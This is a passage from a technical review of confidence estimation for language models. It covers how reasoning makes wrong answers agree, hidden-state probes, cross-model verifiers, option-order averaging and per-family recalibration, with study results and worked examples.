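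Reasoning models often repeat an answer many times before they finish, so the final answer often repeats text already in the reasoning chain. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), three 32-billion-parameter models proposed an answer about eight times per chain on average, but about 87% of the chains contained only one distinct answer.

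Reasoning before answering makes wrong answers look more certain as well as right ones. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with reasoned ones in seven models released in 2024 or earlier. Reasoning raised the probability of the chosen option in both cases, but more when the answer was wrong. Part of that difference may arise because right answers already had higher probabilities, which left less room to rise.

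Reasoning worsened ECE for all seven models on questions where the model chose the same option with and without it. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Over all questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11, because reasoning also made more of its answers right.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers match

If reasoning makes only the token probabilities unreliable, agreement among samples could still reveal errors, depending on how reasoning changes the spread of wrong answers. Althoubi tested this by switching Qwen3's reasoning mode on and off. The model's weights stay the same in both modes, so differences in training cannot explain the results. The full study covered eight models and five sets of questions, with eight samples per question and 74,944 samples in total. Half of the samples came from the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions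 of Qwen3, each run in both modes.

Althoubi's collision index is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If nₐ of a model's n wrong answers are the particular answer a, the index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, with three giving 12, two giving 15 and one giving 20. The index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5), or 0.27. If four had given 12 and two had given 15, it would be (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / 30, or 0.47. The formula leaves out correct answers, so the index and accuracy can rise together.

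The table shows the average index with reasoning off and on, for questions with at least two wrong samples. The last column includes only questions that met this condition in both modes, because the questions that meet it with reasoning on are fewer and harder.

| Questions | Model size | All qualifying questions | Same questions in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.46 |
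| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 → 0.49 | 0.30 → 0.45 |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.13 → 0.26 |
| AIME | 32B | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.14 → 0.27 |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 → 0.59 | too few questions |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.77 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.65 → 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.62 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.77 |

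AMC is another mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects. The index rose in all ten comparisons, nine of which used the same questions in both modes. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of ten rises out of ten would be 1 in 1,024. This figure overstates the evidence because the comparisons share models and so are not independent.

The direction of the rise is consistent, but its size on any one set is uncertain because the 95% intervals exclude zero in only six of the ten comparisons and three of the nine matched ones.

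Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the rise, because a stronger model will more often give the true answer where the key is wrong and be marked wrong for it. Matching the questions does not remove this effect. It would matter most on MATH-500, where the 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning had only 25 questions with two or more errors.

### Fewer questions where the errors matter

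Reasoning also changes how often matching errors can affect a majority vote. If five of eight samples are right, the vote is right even if the other three match. If only three are right, the right answer wins if the five wrong samples split two, two and one, but loses if four of them match.

Althoubi defines the "danger zone" as the questions for which fewer than half of a model's samples are right. Averaged over the ten comparisons, turning reasoning on shrank the danger zone from 36.9% of questions to 13.6%. The effect varied widely. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the danger zone fell from 79.8% to 17.0% on AIME, but only from 47.0% to 33.9% on GPQA Diamond.

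The danger zone also includes questions with no correct samples, where voting cannot help however the errors spread, so Althoubi looked separately at questions with a few correct samples. For the smaller model, a majority vote found the right answer on 6.7% of these questions with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. For the larger model, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Higher collision would explain the lower accuracy with reasoning on, but few questions qualified, and a comparison across all eight models was not statistically significant.

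The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the errors made by the four reasoning models and about the same share of those made by the four other models. Someone who looked only at the benefit of voting would miss that the remaining errors had become more alike.

Agreement stayed useful but ranked answers slightly less well with reasoning on. On MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without it for the smaller model, and 0.939 with reasoning and 0.956 without it for the larger one. On the other four sets combined, the gap was about 0.06 for both models.

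Welch and colleagues found the opposite on three of their four sets of image questions. When the model reasoned, the prediction rejection ratio of agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.684 on visual mathematics. The ratio fell from 0.525 to 0.264 on identifying pet breeds, where reasoning did not improve accuracy.

The two studies used different kinds of models and questions, and made different comparisons. Welch and colleagues compared reasoning with direct answers. Althoubi compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, but even with it off they wrote an average of 1,405 tokens per question, against 6,324 with it on. Some written working may therefore make agreement more informative while much longer reasoning adds nothing further, but neither study tested this.

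### When a higher probability predicts an error

Althoubi also fitted a formula that predicts correctness from a weighted sum of six signals, including agreement, length and the log-probability of the answer. The table gives the weight on log-probability.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.129 | −0.176 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.080 | −0.379 |

In the smaller model, a higher log-probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong answer with reasoning on. In the larger model, the weight on log-probability was negative in both modes, though much closer to zero with reasoning off, so Althoubi claims a reversal only for the smaller model. The weight was also negative in two Olmo reasoning models and positive in two Gemma models without a reasoning mode.

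Althoubi argues that log-probability after a long chain reflects how firmly the chain has settled on its answer. If that answer is wrong, the log-probability is more misleading the more firmly the chain has settled on it.

A negative weight on log-probability in a combined formula means only that, among answers with similar agreement, length and other signals, those with a higher log-probability were more often wrong. Log-probability on its own could still rank answers correctly. Althoubi gives no intervals for the weights and fitted them on MATH-500, where the smaller model with reasoning got only about 170 of 4,000 samples wrong.

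Two other studies found that answer probability loses most of its power to predict correctness after reasoning, which is a weaker result than a reversal. In Kumaran's tests of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 235B with reasoning, correctness typically explained only 0.6% of the variation in answer log-probability. Without reasoning, it explained 14% for the same Qwen model on one set of factual questions. When Welch and colleagues tested a Qwen vision model on visual mathematics, the correlation between answer probability and correctness was +0.28 in the standard version and −0.05 in the version trained to reason.

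### What remains untested

The evidence that reasoning makes errors more alike comes mainly from one family of models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Current leading models may behave differently. Althoubi also used only eight samples per question and a single random seed.

Switching a reasoning mode on or off also does not show how the length of reasoning affects answers. Althoubi cites earlier work in which researchers forced models to keep reasoning past their natural stopping point. The models' answers became more varied and less accurate, so longer reasoning does not always make answers more alike.

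Bahuguna tried to extend the work to three reasoning models but could not on a small budget. One was unavailable, another answered only 65% of the time even with 16,384 tokens per reply, and the third used up 4,096 tokens without reaching an answer. The evidence that the answer-token margin cannot separate right from wrong answers to the same question therefore still comes from one 7-billion-parameter model without a reasoning mode.

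## Which signals outside the distribution help?

Hidden states and a second model help most with errors that a model repeats on every sample. In Tan and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy detected these errors little or no better than guessing. A classifier that used the model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.75–0.86, and adding a second model's hidden states raised this to 0.81–0.93. Both methods require training on graded answers. A record of past answers also improves confidence scores, but its effect on repeated errors is unknown. Correcting for overused option labels works only if the label or its position caused the error.

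Combining more scores from the same model's output is less promising. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found in *Verify when Uncertain* that agreement-based methods did nearly as well as a classifier trained on graded answers and given the same information. Comparing the answers with a second model's raised the performance such a classifier could reach. In a small test on 50 GPQA questions, Ding averaged the ranks of agreement, stated confidence and P(True). The average had a correlation of 0.30 with correctness, compared with 0.31 for agreement alone.

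### Which answer the model gave

If a model overuses a label, one can divide each label's probability by the model's general preference for that label and rescale the results to add up to one:

corrected p(a) = [p(a) / b(a)] / Σ [p(j) / b(j)], summed over all labels j.

Here b(a) is the probability the model gives label a when the content offers no reason to prefer any answer. In this invented example, the model overuses A.

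| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on this question, p | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| General preference, b | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| p divided by b | 1.125 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Corrected probability | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The top answer changes from A to B, a change that entropy could not have prompted because it ignores the labels.

One way to estimate b is to give the model an input with no content. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) did this in *Calibrate Before Use* with GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are long superseded. When they replaced the review with "N/A" in a prompt that asked GPT-3 to label film reviews, the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, which should have been 50%. After the correction, a review needs a probability above 61.8% to count as positive.

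Contextual calibration needs no graded answers, and it raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues used "calibration" in the sense of zeroing a weighing scale, rather than matching confidence to accuracy. The method assumes that every label should be equally likely when the input has no content. If most reviews really are positive, the correction may remove a useful expectation along with the bias.

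*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested a similar correction on multiple-choice questions. Dividing by the model's letter preferences evened out how often it chose each letter, but did less to stop its answers from changing when the options were reordered. As a check, the researchers assigned the same preferences to the wrong letters, and the imbalance grew.

### Averaging over option orders

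Asking the question several times with the options in different places avoids the need to estimate b. With four options, one can shift every option along by one place each time until each has appeared in every position, then average the probabilities by content:

average p(option) = ¼ Σ p(option | order k), for k = 1 to 4.

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested this on two small Qwen3 models with 1,200 questions each. They also tested versions compressed by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. One question was what would be most useful during a power failure. In all four orders of the options, the compressed 0.6-billion-parameter model chose whichever came first. Averaging each option's probability over the four orders gave the correct one, flashlights and batteries, 0.38 and the runner-up 0.24.

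The table compares a single order with the average of four.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 49% → 55% | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.182 → 0.032 | 0.687 → 0.721 |
| 1.7B | 67% → 71% | 0.91 → 0.80 | 0.240 → 0.084 | 0.777 → 0.796 |
| 0.6B, compressed | 35% → 48% | 0.68 → 0.39 | 0.332 → 0.087 | 0.560 → 0.658 |

Averaging greatly improved calibration, but improved discrimination only slightly in the uncompressed models. Discrimination improved more in the compressed model because it had chosen A 78% of the time. Averaging did not remove all sensitivity to order. When Khan and colleagues repeated the procedure starting from the reversed list, the uncompressed models changed their answers on 19% and 15% of questions.

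*PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific papers. On 50 test questions, it chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. D was also the last option, so the counts could not distinguish a bias toward the letter from a bias toward the position. Moving the option texts between letters corrects for both. The developers asked each question with the options in three orders and took the majority answer. On a separate set of questions, this changed two answers, both from wrong to right, and raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.2%.

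Neither correction can fix a preference for an option's content. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.90 as the capital of Australia wherever the option appears, the average over orders is still 0.90. An "N/A" prompt does not mention Australia, so it can reveal at most a general preference for common answers. For example, GPT-3 often answered "America" to questions about places, and Zhao and colleagues tried prompts such as "N/A was born in" to measure that preference.

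### What hidden states add

Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token, layer by layer, before it produces an output. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether an answer is correct. A simple version is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the hidden state at the last token of the answer. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on answers that they have graded. Two questions with identical answer distributions can have different hidden states, so a probe can give them different scores.

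*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on 11 open models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. It used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

| Signal on TruthfulQA | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe fitted with graded answers, 11 models | 0.80–0.97 |
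| Features of hidden states found without grades | 0.51–0.62 |
| Semantic entropy, four models | 0.55–0.60 |
| P(True), four models | 0.44–0.64 |

The features in the second row include the length of the hidden-state vector and its distance from other such vectors. Grades were therefore important, although contrast-consistent search, a more elaborate method that doesn't use them, scored between 0.54 and 0.85.

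A probe may not need many graded answers. Cho and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that averages the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers separately, then checks which average a new answer's hidden state is closer to. On GPT-2, this rule had an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 graded answers and 0.76 with 100.

Hidden states improved on output-based scores most where misconceptions made the output misleading, and the advantage largely disappeared on ordinary questions. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.48 on TruthfulQA, while the averaging rule scored 0.93. On three other question sets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 and the averaging rule scored 0.91 to 0.97.

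Cho and colleagues had the models read correct and incorrect answers taken from the datasets. The results show that hidden states distinguish true answers from false ones that the model has been given. They do not show that a probe would catch a model's own mistakes, because a model may process an error differently when it produces the error itself.

### Probes on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues did test probes on the models' own errors. Their probe was a small neural network that used the hidden state of the answer's last token, taken from the layer that worked best on separate validation questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs for four models on TriviaQA and SciQ.

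| Where the training answers came from | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Same question set as the test | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The probes were less accurate on self-consistent errors but still far better than semantic entropy. These results may overstate the probes' accuracy, because the training data for each test contained only the type of error being tested. A probe trained on an ordinary mix of errors might learn mostly from the inconsistent ones.

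Cho and colleagues found that probes lost much more performance when moved between datasets. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets. On HaluEval, a set of question, passage and answer triples, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. A new probe fitted on HaluEval scored 0.99, so the hidden states did contain the necessary information, but the TruthfulQA probes had learned the wrong pattern for detecting it.

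Training on several datasets at once mostly fixed this. When Cho and colleagues trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, the five instruction-tuned models averaged 0.73 to 0.91, while the three GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. The GPT-2 models were also smaller, so the experiment cannot show whether size or instruction tuning mattered.

### A probe on a second model

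A second model can help if it does not share the first model's mistake. Tan and colleagues gave the question and the first model's answer to another model, the verifier, and trained a separate probe on the verifier's hidden states. Each probe produces an error score, and a weighted average combines them:

score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the verifier.

If the first model's probe gives 0.2 and the verifier's gives 0.8, the combined score is 0.50 with λ = 0.5 and 0.71 with λ = 0.85. Tan and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that worked best on validation questions.

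For Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the verifier raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.866 when the probes were trained on SciQ, and from 0.729 to 0.829 when they were trained on TriviaQA. Across all four models and both datasets, the gains were 0.015 to 0.082 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.050 to 0.100 when they were trained on one and tested on the other.

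The gain could come from combining two different perspectives or simply from using a better model. Tan and colleagues' comparison of verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B helps separate these explanations. The first model's probe scored 0.825 on these errors.

| Verifier | λ | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
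| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With the 72-billion-parameter verifier, the best λ was 1, so the first model's hidden states added nothing. The 70-billion-parameter verifier did nearly as well alone as in combination. Most of the gain from large verifiers therefore seems to come from their greater ability. The 3-billion-parameter verifiers are better evidence that combining perspectives helps, because each was slightly worse than the first model's own probe but still improved the combined score. Those gains were only 0.011 and 0.020, and Tan and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

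A large verifier could check a commercial model whose hidden states are not public, because the verifier needs only the text of the question and answer. Its probe still needs graded examples.

### Disagreement between models, without grades

Other methods use a second model without any graded answers. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measured how similar a model's answers were to one another and to other models' answers:

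own variation = 1 − average similarity among the model's answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

cross-model term = total uncertainty − own variation.

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the variation among its answers is zero. But if that answer's average similarity to other models' answers is 0.3, the cross-model term is 0.7, which flags the answer as doubtful.

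Hamidieh and colleagues describe total uncertainty as the sum of the variation in a model's own answers and a cross-model term. The model's similarity to itself cancels out in that sum, so the total depends on agreement across models instead of self-agreement.

They tested the score on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten sets of questions and tasks. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared ten samples from one model with two from each of the five. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC on every set. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, 0.14 on questions within a conversation, and 0.13 on German–English translation. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models.

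The method also helped among the 5% of answers that varied least, where wrong answers still had a larger cross-model term than correct ones. To save money, Xue and colleagues consulted a second model only when self-agreement was in an uncertain middle range. That rule would skip the errors where a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Disagreement is less informative when a question has many good answers. Two accurate summaries of an article can differ so much that the score flags both. Disagreement also misses mistakes that models share, which are common on some question sets. Hamidieh and colleagues found only small gains on TruthfulQA. They attribute this to the variety of correct answers, but shared misconceptions could also explain it.

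Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a cheaper method in which the verifier reads the first model's answer without writing one. Their score, cross-model perplexity, measures how improbable the verifier finds the answer:

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(token t)),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the verifier's probability for each token, given the question and the preceding tokens. For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 1.25 and a probability of 0.01 gives 100.

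On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. The verifier was at least as accurate as the first model in every pair, but a larger lead in accuracy did not predict a better AUROC on MMLU, so differences in training may matter more there than ability.

The gain was smaller on grade-school mathematics, where the average AUROC was 0.62, against 0.58 for token entropy. Having the verifier solve the problem and comparing the two answers worked much better, averaging 0.90 over the pairs in which the verifier was clearly more accurate. This takes more computation because the verifier has to write out a solution. On trivia questions with supporting text, cross-model perplexity did worse than guessing for one pair of almost equally accurate models, scoring 0.42 against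 0.85 for the first model's entropy. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the two models lacked the same knowledge.

### A record of past answers

Records of which answers were right or wrong contain outcomes, which an answer distribution lacks. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on such records from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. There were about 10,000 training entries per model, each containing a question, the name of the model that answered, its full response and a grade. The trained Qwen3-8B predicts whether a new response is correct, and its probability of replying "yes" is the confidence score.

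The table shows how well this general model judged two of the eight models on MMLU. A specific model learned from only one model's record, so it had about an eighth as much data as the general model.

| Method | ECE, Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | ECE, Gemma 3 27B | AUROC, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) without training | 0.219 | 0.807 | 0.197 | 0.707 |
| Specific model | 0.017 | 0.857 | 0.037 | 0.811 |
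| General model | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.029 | 0.865 |

Training on any record removed most of the calibration error. Using records from several models mainly improved discrimination. The general model also did better than the specific ones on Spider, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model can judge itself better than another model can. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success about equally well, at 78.2%. When both could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging either model, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

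When a version of the general model was given only the question and the chosen letter, removing the name of the answering model lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. The general model, in effect a second model trained to grade, must therefore rely mostly on its own knowledge and on patterns common to many models, rather than on the habits of one.

The general model also worked for models outside its training data. On Phi-3-mini, it had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a specific model trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. On Qwen3-32B, the general model scored 0.877 and the specific model 0.876.

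Transfer to new questions was less complete. After training on MMLU, the general model ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a specific model trained on TriviaQA, with AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.895. But its probabilities were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.105 against the specific model's 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA record, about 700 answers, lowered its ECE to 0.031.

A record of a model's past answers and their grades can also help without training. Xiao and colleagues found the five past questions most similar to the new one and put them in the judge's prompt, together with the model's answers and grades. This raised Qwen3-32B's AUROC for judging Gemma 3 27B from 0.725 to 0.796, but the smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit.

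### Training a model on its own record

A model can also learn from its own record to predict success before it answers. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers per question and labelled each question by whether the model could solve it. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one of the five answers was correct. These labels distinguish a question the model always gets right from one it always gets wrong in the same way, although its answers agree completely in both cases.

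After reinforcement learning on these labels, Qwen3-4B scored a macro F1 of 0.80 on mathematics, compared with 0.78 for self-consistency and 0.75 for semantic entropy. (Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms for each label, with 1 as the maximum.) The gain was small, but the prediction took only about 151 tokens, while the other two methods each needed five full answers.

The training method mattered because the same model still had to solve problems. Models trained by imitation to output just the label kept, on average, 34% of their original performance on mathematics and 20% on science. Reinforcement learning preserved nearly all of the original performance in both.

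### Access, grades and transfer

The signals differ in what they require and in how well they work on new questions.

| Signal | Access needed | Graded answers needed | Transfer to new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label correction | answer probabilities, or repeated queries in new orders | none | a new prompt requires a new estimate of b |
| Hidden-state probe | the model's hidden states | 25 gave a usable score on GPT-2 | often poor from one dataset, better from several |
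| Cross-model probe | the verifier's hidden states, and usually the first model's | yes, to train both probes | 0.79–0.88 AUROC on self-consistent errors from the other question set |
| Cross-model disagreement | other models' answers, or a verifier's token probabilities | none | depends on whether the models share errors |
| Generalized Correctness Model | text of the question and answer | about 10,000 for each of eight models | good ranking, but probabilities needed recalibration |

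The AUROCs in these studies can't be used to rank the methods, because each study used different models and a different mix of errors. Only Tan and colleagues measured self-consistent errors separately, and all their models date from 2024. Xiao and colleagues did not report how often their general model catches a wrong answer that another model repeats on every sample. Their method could catch such errors because it does not use agreement between samples, but a high average AUROC could also come mostly from errors that agreement would have caught.

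## What does knowing the task family add?

A question's family, such as its subject, format or number of options, is often easier to observe than hidden states or a second model's answer. Knowing the family helps most when high agreement corresponds to different accuracy in different families. A single recalibration map ignores these differences, so its probabilities can be right on average but wrong in every family. Fitting a separate map for each family corrects this, but requires graded answers from each one.

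### Completing the two-family example

In the invented mix of ordinary and trap questions, 20% are traps. Recalibrating on agreement alone assigns 78% confidence to every high-agreement answer and 48% to every low-agreement one. The table compares this with maps that use the family label.

| Information used | Ordinary, high | Ordinary, low | Trap, high | Trap, low | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
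| Agreement only | 78% | 48% | 78% | 48% | 0.191 | 0.635 |
| Family only | 84% | 84% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 0.138 | 0.755 |
| Both | 95% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.104 | 0.890 |

The last row matches the true accuracies. If a set of answers is right with frequency p and each has a score of p, its Brier score is p(1 − p). Weighting the four cells by their shares of all questions gives

0.60 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.104.

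Predicting the overall accuracy, 70.5%, every time would give a Brier score of 0.208. Using agreement alone improves that by 0.017, and using the family label alone improves it by 0.070. Using both improves it by 0.104, more than the sum of the two, because the label also determines how to interpret agreement.

The task-family label alone predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.755 because it separates an easy family from a hard one. It can't separate right from wrong answers within a family, so a high AUROC over a mix of families can come mostly from differences in difficulty.

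### Why each family needs its own slope

Isotonic regression and temperature scaling never give an answer with a higher raw score lower confidence. On the traps, accuracy is 10% when agreement is high and 40% when it is low, so the best map under this constraint assigns 17.5% to both levels and loses the difference in accuracy between them. Platt scaling can reverse the order, but only if the fit allows a negative slope.

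A separate constant for each family is not enough either. Suppose a model predicts

log-odds of being right = a + b × agreement,

where agreement is 1 if high and 0 if low. Each family has its own intercept a, but both share the slope b. The ordinary questions need a slope of ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.50/0.50) = +2.94, and the traps need ln(0.10/0.90) − ln(0.40/0.60) = −1.79. The maximum-likelihood fit settles on about +2.07 because most of the questions are ordinary.

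| | Ordinary, high | Ordinary, low | Trap, high | Trap, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Shared slope | 92% | 59% | 22% | 3% |

The model gives answers to low-agreement traps a 3% chance of being right, but 40% of them are right. The overall Brier score is still 0.115, not far from the ideal 0.104, and the AUROC is 0.879. Low-agreement traps make up only 5% of the questions, so the overall scores barely reflect that the model ranks the traps in the wrong order.

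A signal can change direction in real models too. Althoubi found that, after controlling for agreement and other signals, a higher answer log-probability in one Qwen model predicted correct answers with reasoning off but errors with reasoning on. Agreement itself seems to change direction less often, and Ding found no such reversals in the GPT-4.1 models.

### Why one entropy value means different things

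The number of options affects entropy even when the top probability does not change. If a model puts 0.70 on one option and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is 1.36 bits with four options and 1.92 bits with twelve. Dividing by the maximum possible entropy does not remove this effect. The confidence measure 1 − H/log k, where H is the entropy and k the number of options, is 0.32 with four options and 0.46 with twelve.

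Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, found a much larger gap in Laya, a model that returns a probability for each option on a list. Laya reports this same entropy-based confidence. It averaged 0.30 on questions with three to five options and 0.94 on questions with twelve, but accuracy was nearly the same, at 68.7% and 72.2%. Part of the gap comes from Laya's settings, which divide the logits by 1.76 for the shorter lists, flattening the distribution, and by 0.5 for the longer ones, sharpening it.

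A consistency score also means something different on harder questions, because a model can be just as consistent on questions it usually gets wrong. Stated confidence has a similar problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% across its question sets and finds overconfidence on tasks such as logical reasoning and hallucination detection.

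Entropy summed over tokens grows with the length of the text, so it is only loosely comparable to the entropy of an answer distribution. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) measured this total in small open models working alone and in teams. Qwen models had totals from 100 to 1,000 and Llama models mostly stayed below 100, yet the Qwen models were more accurate. Low entropy in the first round predicted success on grade-school mathematics, but higher average entropy per agent predicted success on the harder MATH-500 problems.

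### Questions with several right answers

Agreement also falls when a question has more than one right answer. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, illustrate this with 20 replies to each of two questions. The first question asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol, and 18 replies give acetaminophen. The second asks for any over-the-counter headache drug, and 6 replies give acetaminophen and 12 give ibuprofen. Each question gets 18 right replies, but confidence in acetaminophen drops from 0.9 to 0.3. If the two wrong replies to each question match, entropy rises from 0.47 to 1.30 bits.

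MACE, a benchmark built to measure the effect, has 12,000 factual questions in six domains. Each question asks for a single answer but has 1, 2, 4 or 6 right ones. Questions in a domain share templates to keep their difficulty similar. For example, a question about who won an award has more right answers if it covers more years. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Number of right answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
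|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Agreement | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8% | 57.9% | 49.7% | 45.2% |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 75.4% |

Agreement was 3 points above accuracy on questions with one right answer and 26 points below it on questions with six. P(True) changed less because it is based on evaluating a proposed answer instead of counting how often the model gives it, but it was too high throughout. Agreement fell nearly three times as much for the 70-billion-parameter model as for the 8-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's ability to produce more of the right answers, which it alternates among.

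Their remedy, semantic confidence aggregation, adds up the probabilities of all the plausible answers:

confidence = Σ P(C), summed over groups with P(C) > τ,

where P(C) is the sum of the token-based probabilities of the sampled replies with meaning C, and τ is a cut-off that can be zero. In the headache example, this counts both drugs towards confidence. Using each group's share of the samples would not work without a cut-off, because the shares add up to 1 for every question. Token probabilities avoid this because their sum can be low when a model spreads its probability over many replies that the samples do not include.

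Aggregation recovered only a little of the lost discrimination. When Wang and colleagues mixed all four kinds of question, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.802 to 0.753, and the AUROC of aggregation with τ at zero fell from 0.805 to 0.767. They evaluated aggregation by AUROC, so we cannot tell from their results whether its sums are accurate probabilities.

Aggregation also cannot detect systematic bias. If a model puts 0.90 on a wrong answer, adding the probabilities of its other answers can only increase the confidence. A family label would instead help by allowing separate calibration maps for questions with one right answer and questions with several. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and users often don't know how many right answers a question has.

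### Separate maps in practice

A low overall ECE can hide calibration errors that cancel across groups of questions. Khan and Misri tested Laya on 1,065 synthetic questions, which they grouped by question type and number of options. The overall ECE was 0.073, but the average over the four groups was 0.143. Laya was underconfident on questions with three to five options, where confidence averaged 63% and accuracy was 69%. It was overconfident on questions with twelve options, where confidence averaged 95% and accuracy was 72%.

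A single temperature raised the overall ECE to 0.173 because the two groups needed opposite corrections. A separate temperature for each group lowered the average group ECE from 0.143 to 0.073, and ten graded answers per group were enough to reach 0.089. More flexible methods needed more data to come close to that level: about 20 answers per group for Platt scaling, 40 for histogram binning and 80 for isotonic regression.

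These gains come partly from undoing Laya's own settings, which had sharpened the probabilities for long lists. The test conditions were also favorable, because the same language model wrote and labelled the questions used for fitting and testing. When Khan and Misri left one of their seven question sets out of the fitting and tested on it, the average group ECE was 0.099. Separate temperatures helped 31 of 33 versions of the model when the questions were split at random, but only 21 when a whole set was left out.

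Other studies also find that family-specific maps can work with little data, though the gains are not always large. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) recalibrated five small models on three sets of mathematics problems. Isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 graded answers from the same set, but the number needed varied with difficulty.

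*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports benefits from fitting maps locally instead of to all examples at once. The differences can be small. In one result for isotonic regression, local fitting lowered ECE from 0.05 to 0.04, and in another it left ECE at 0.05.

### Multicalibration

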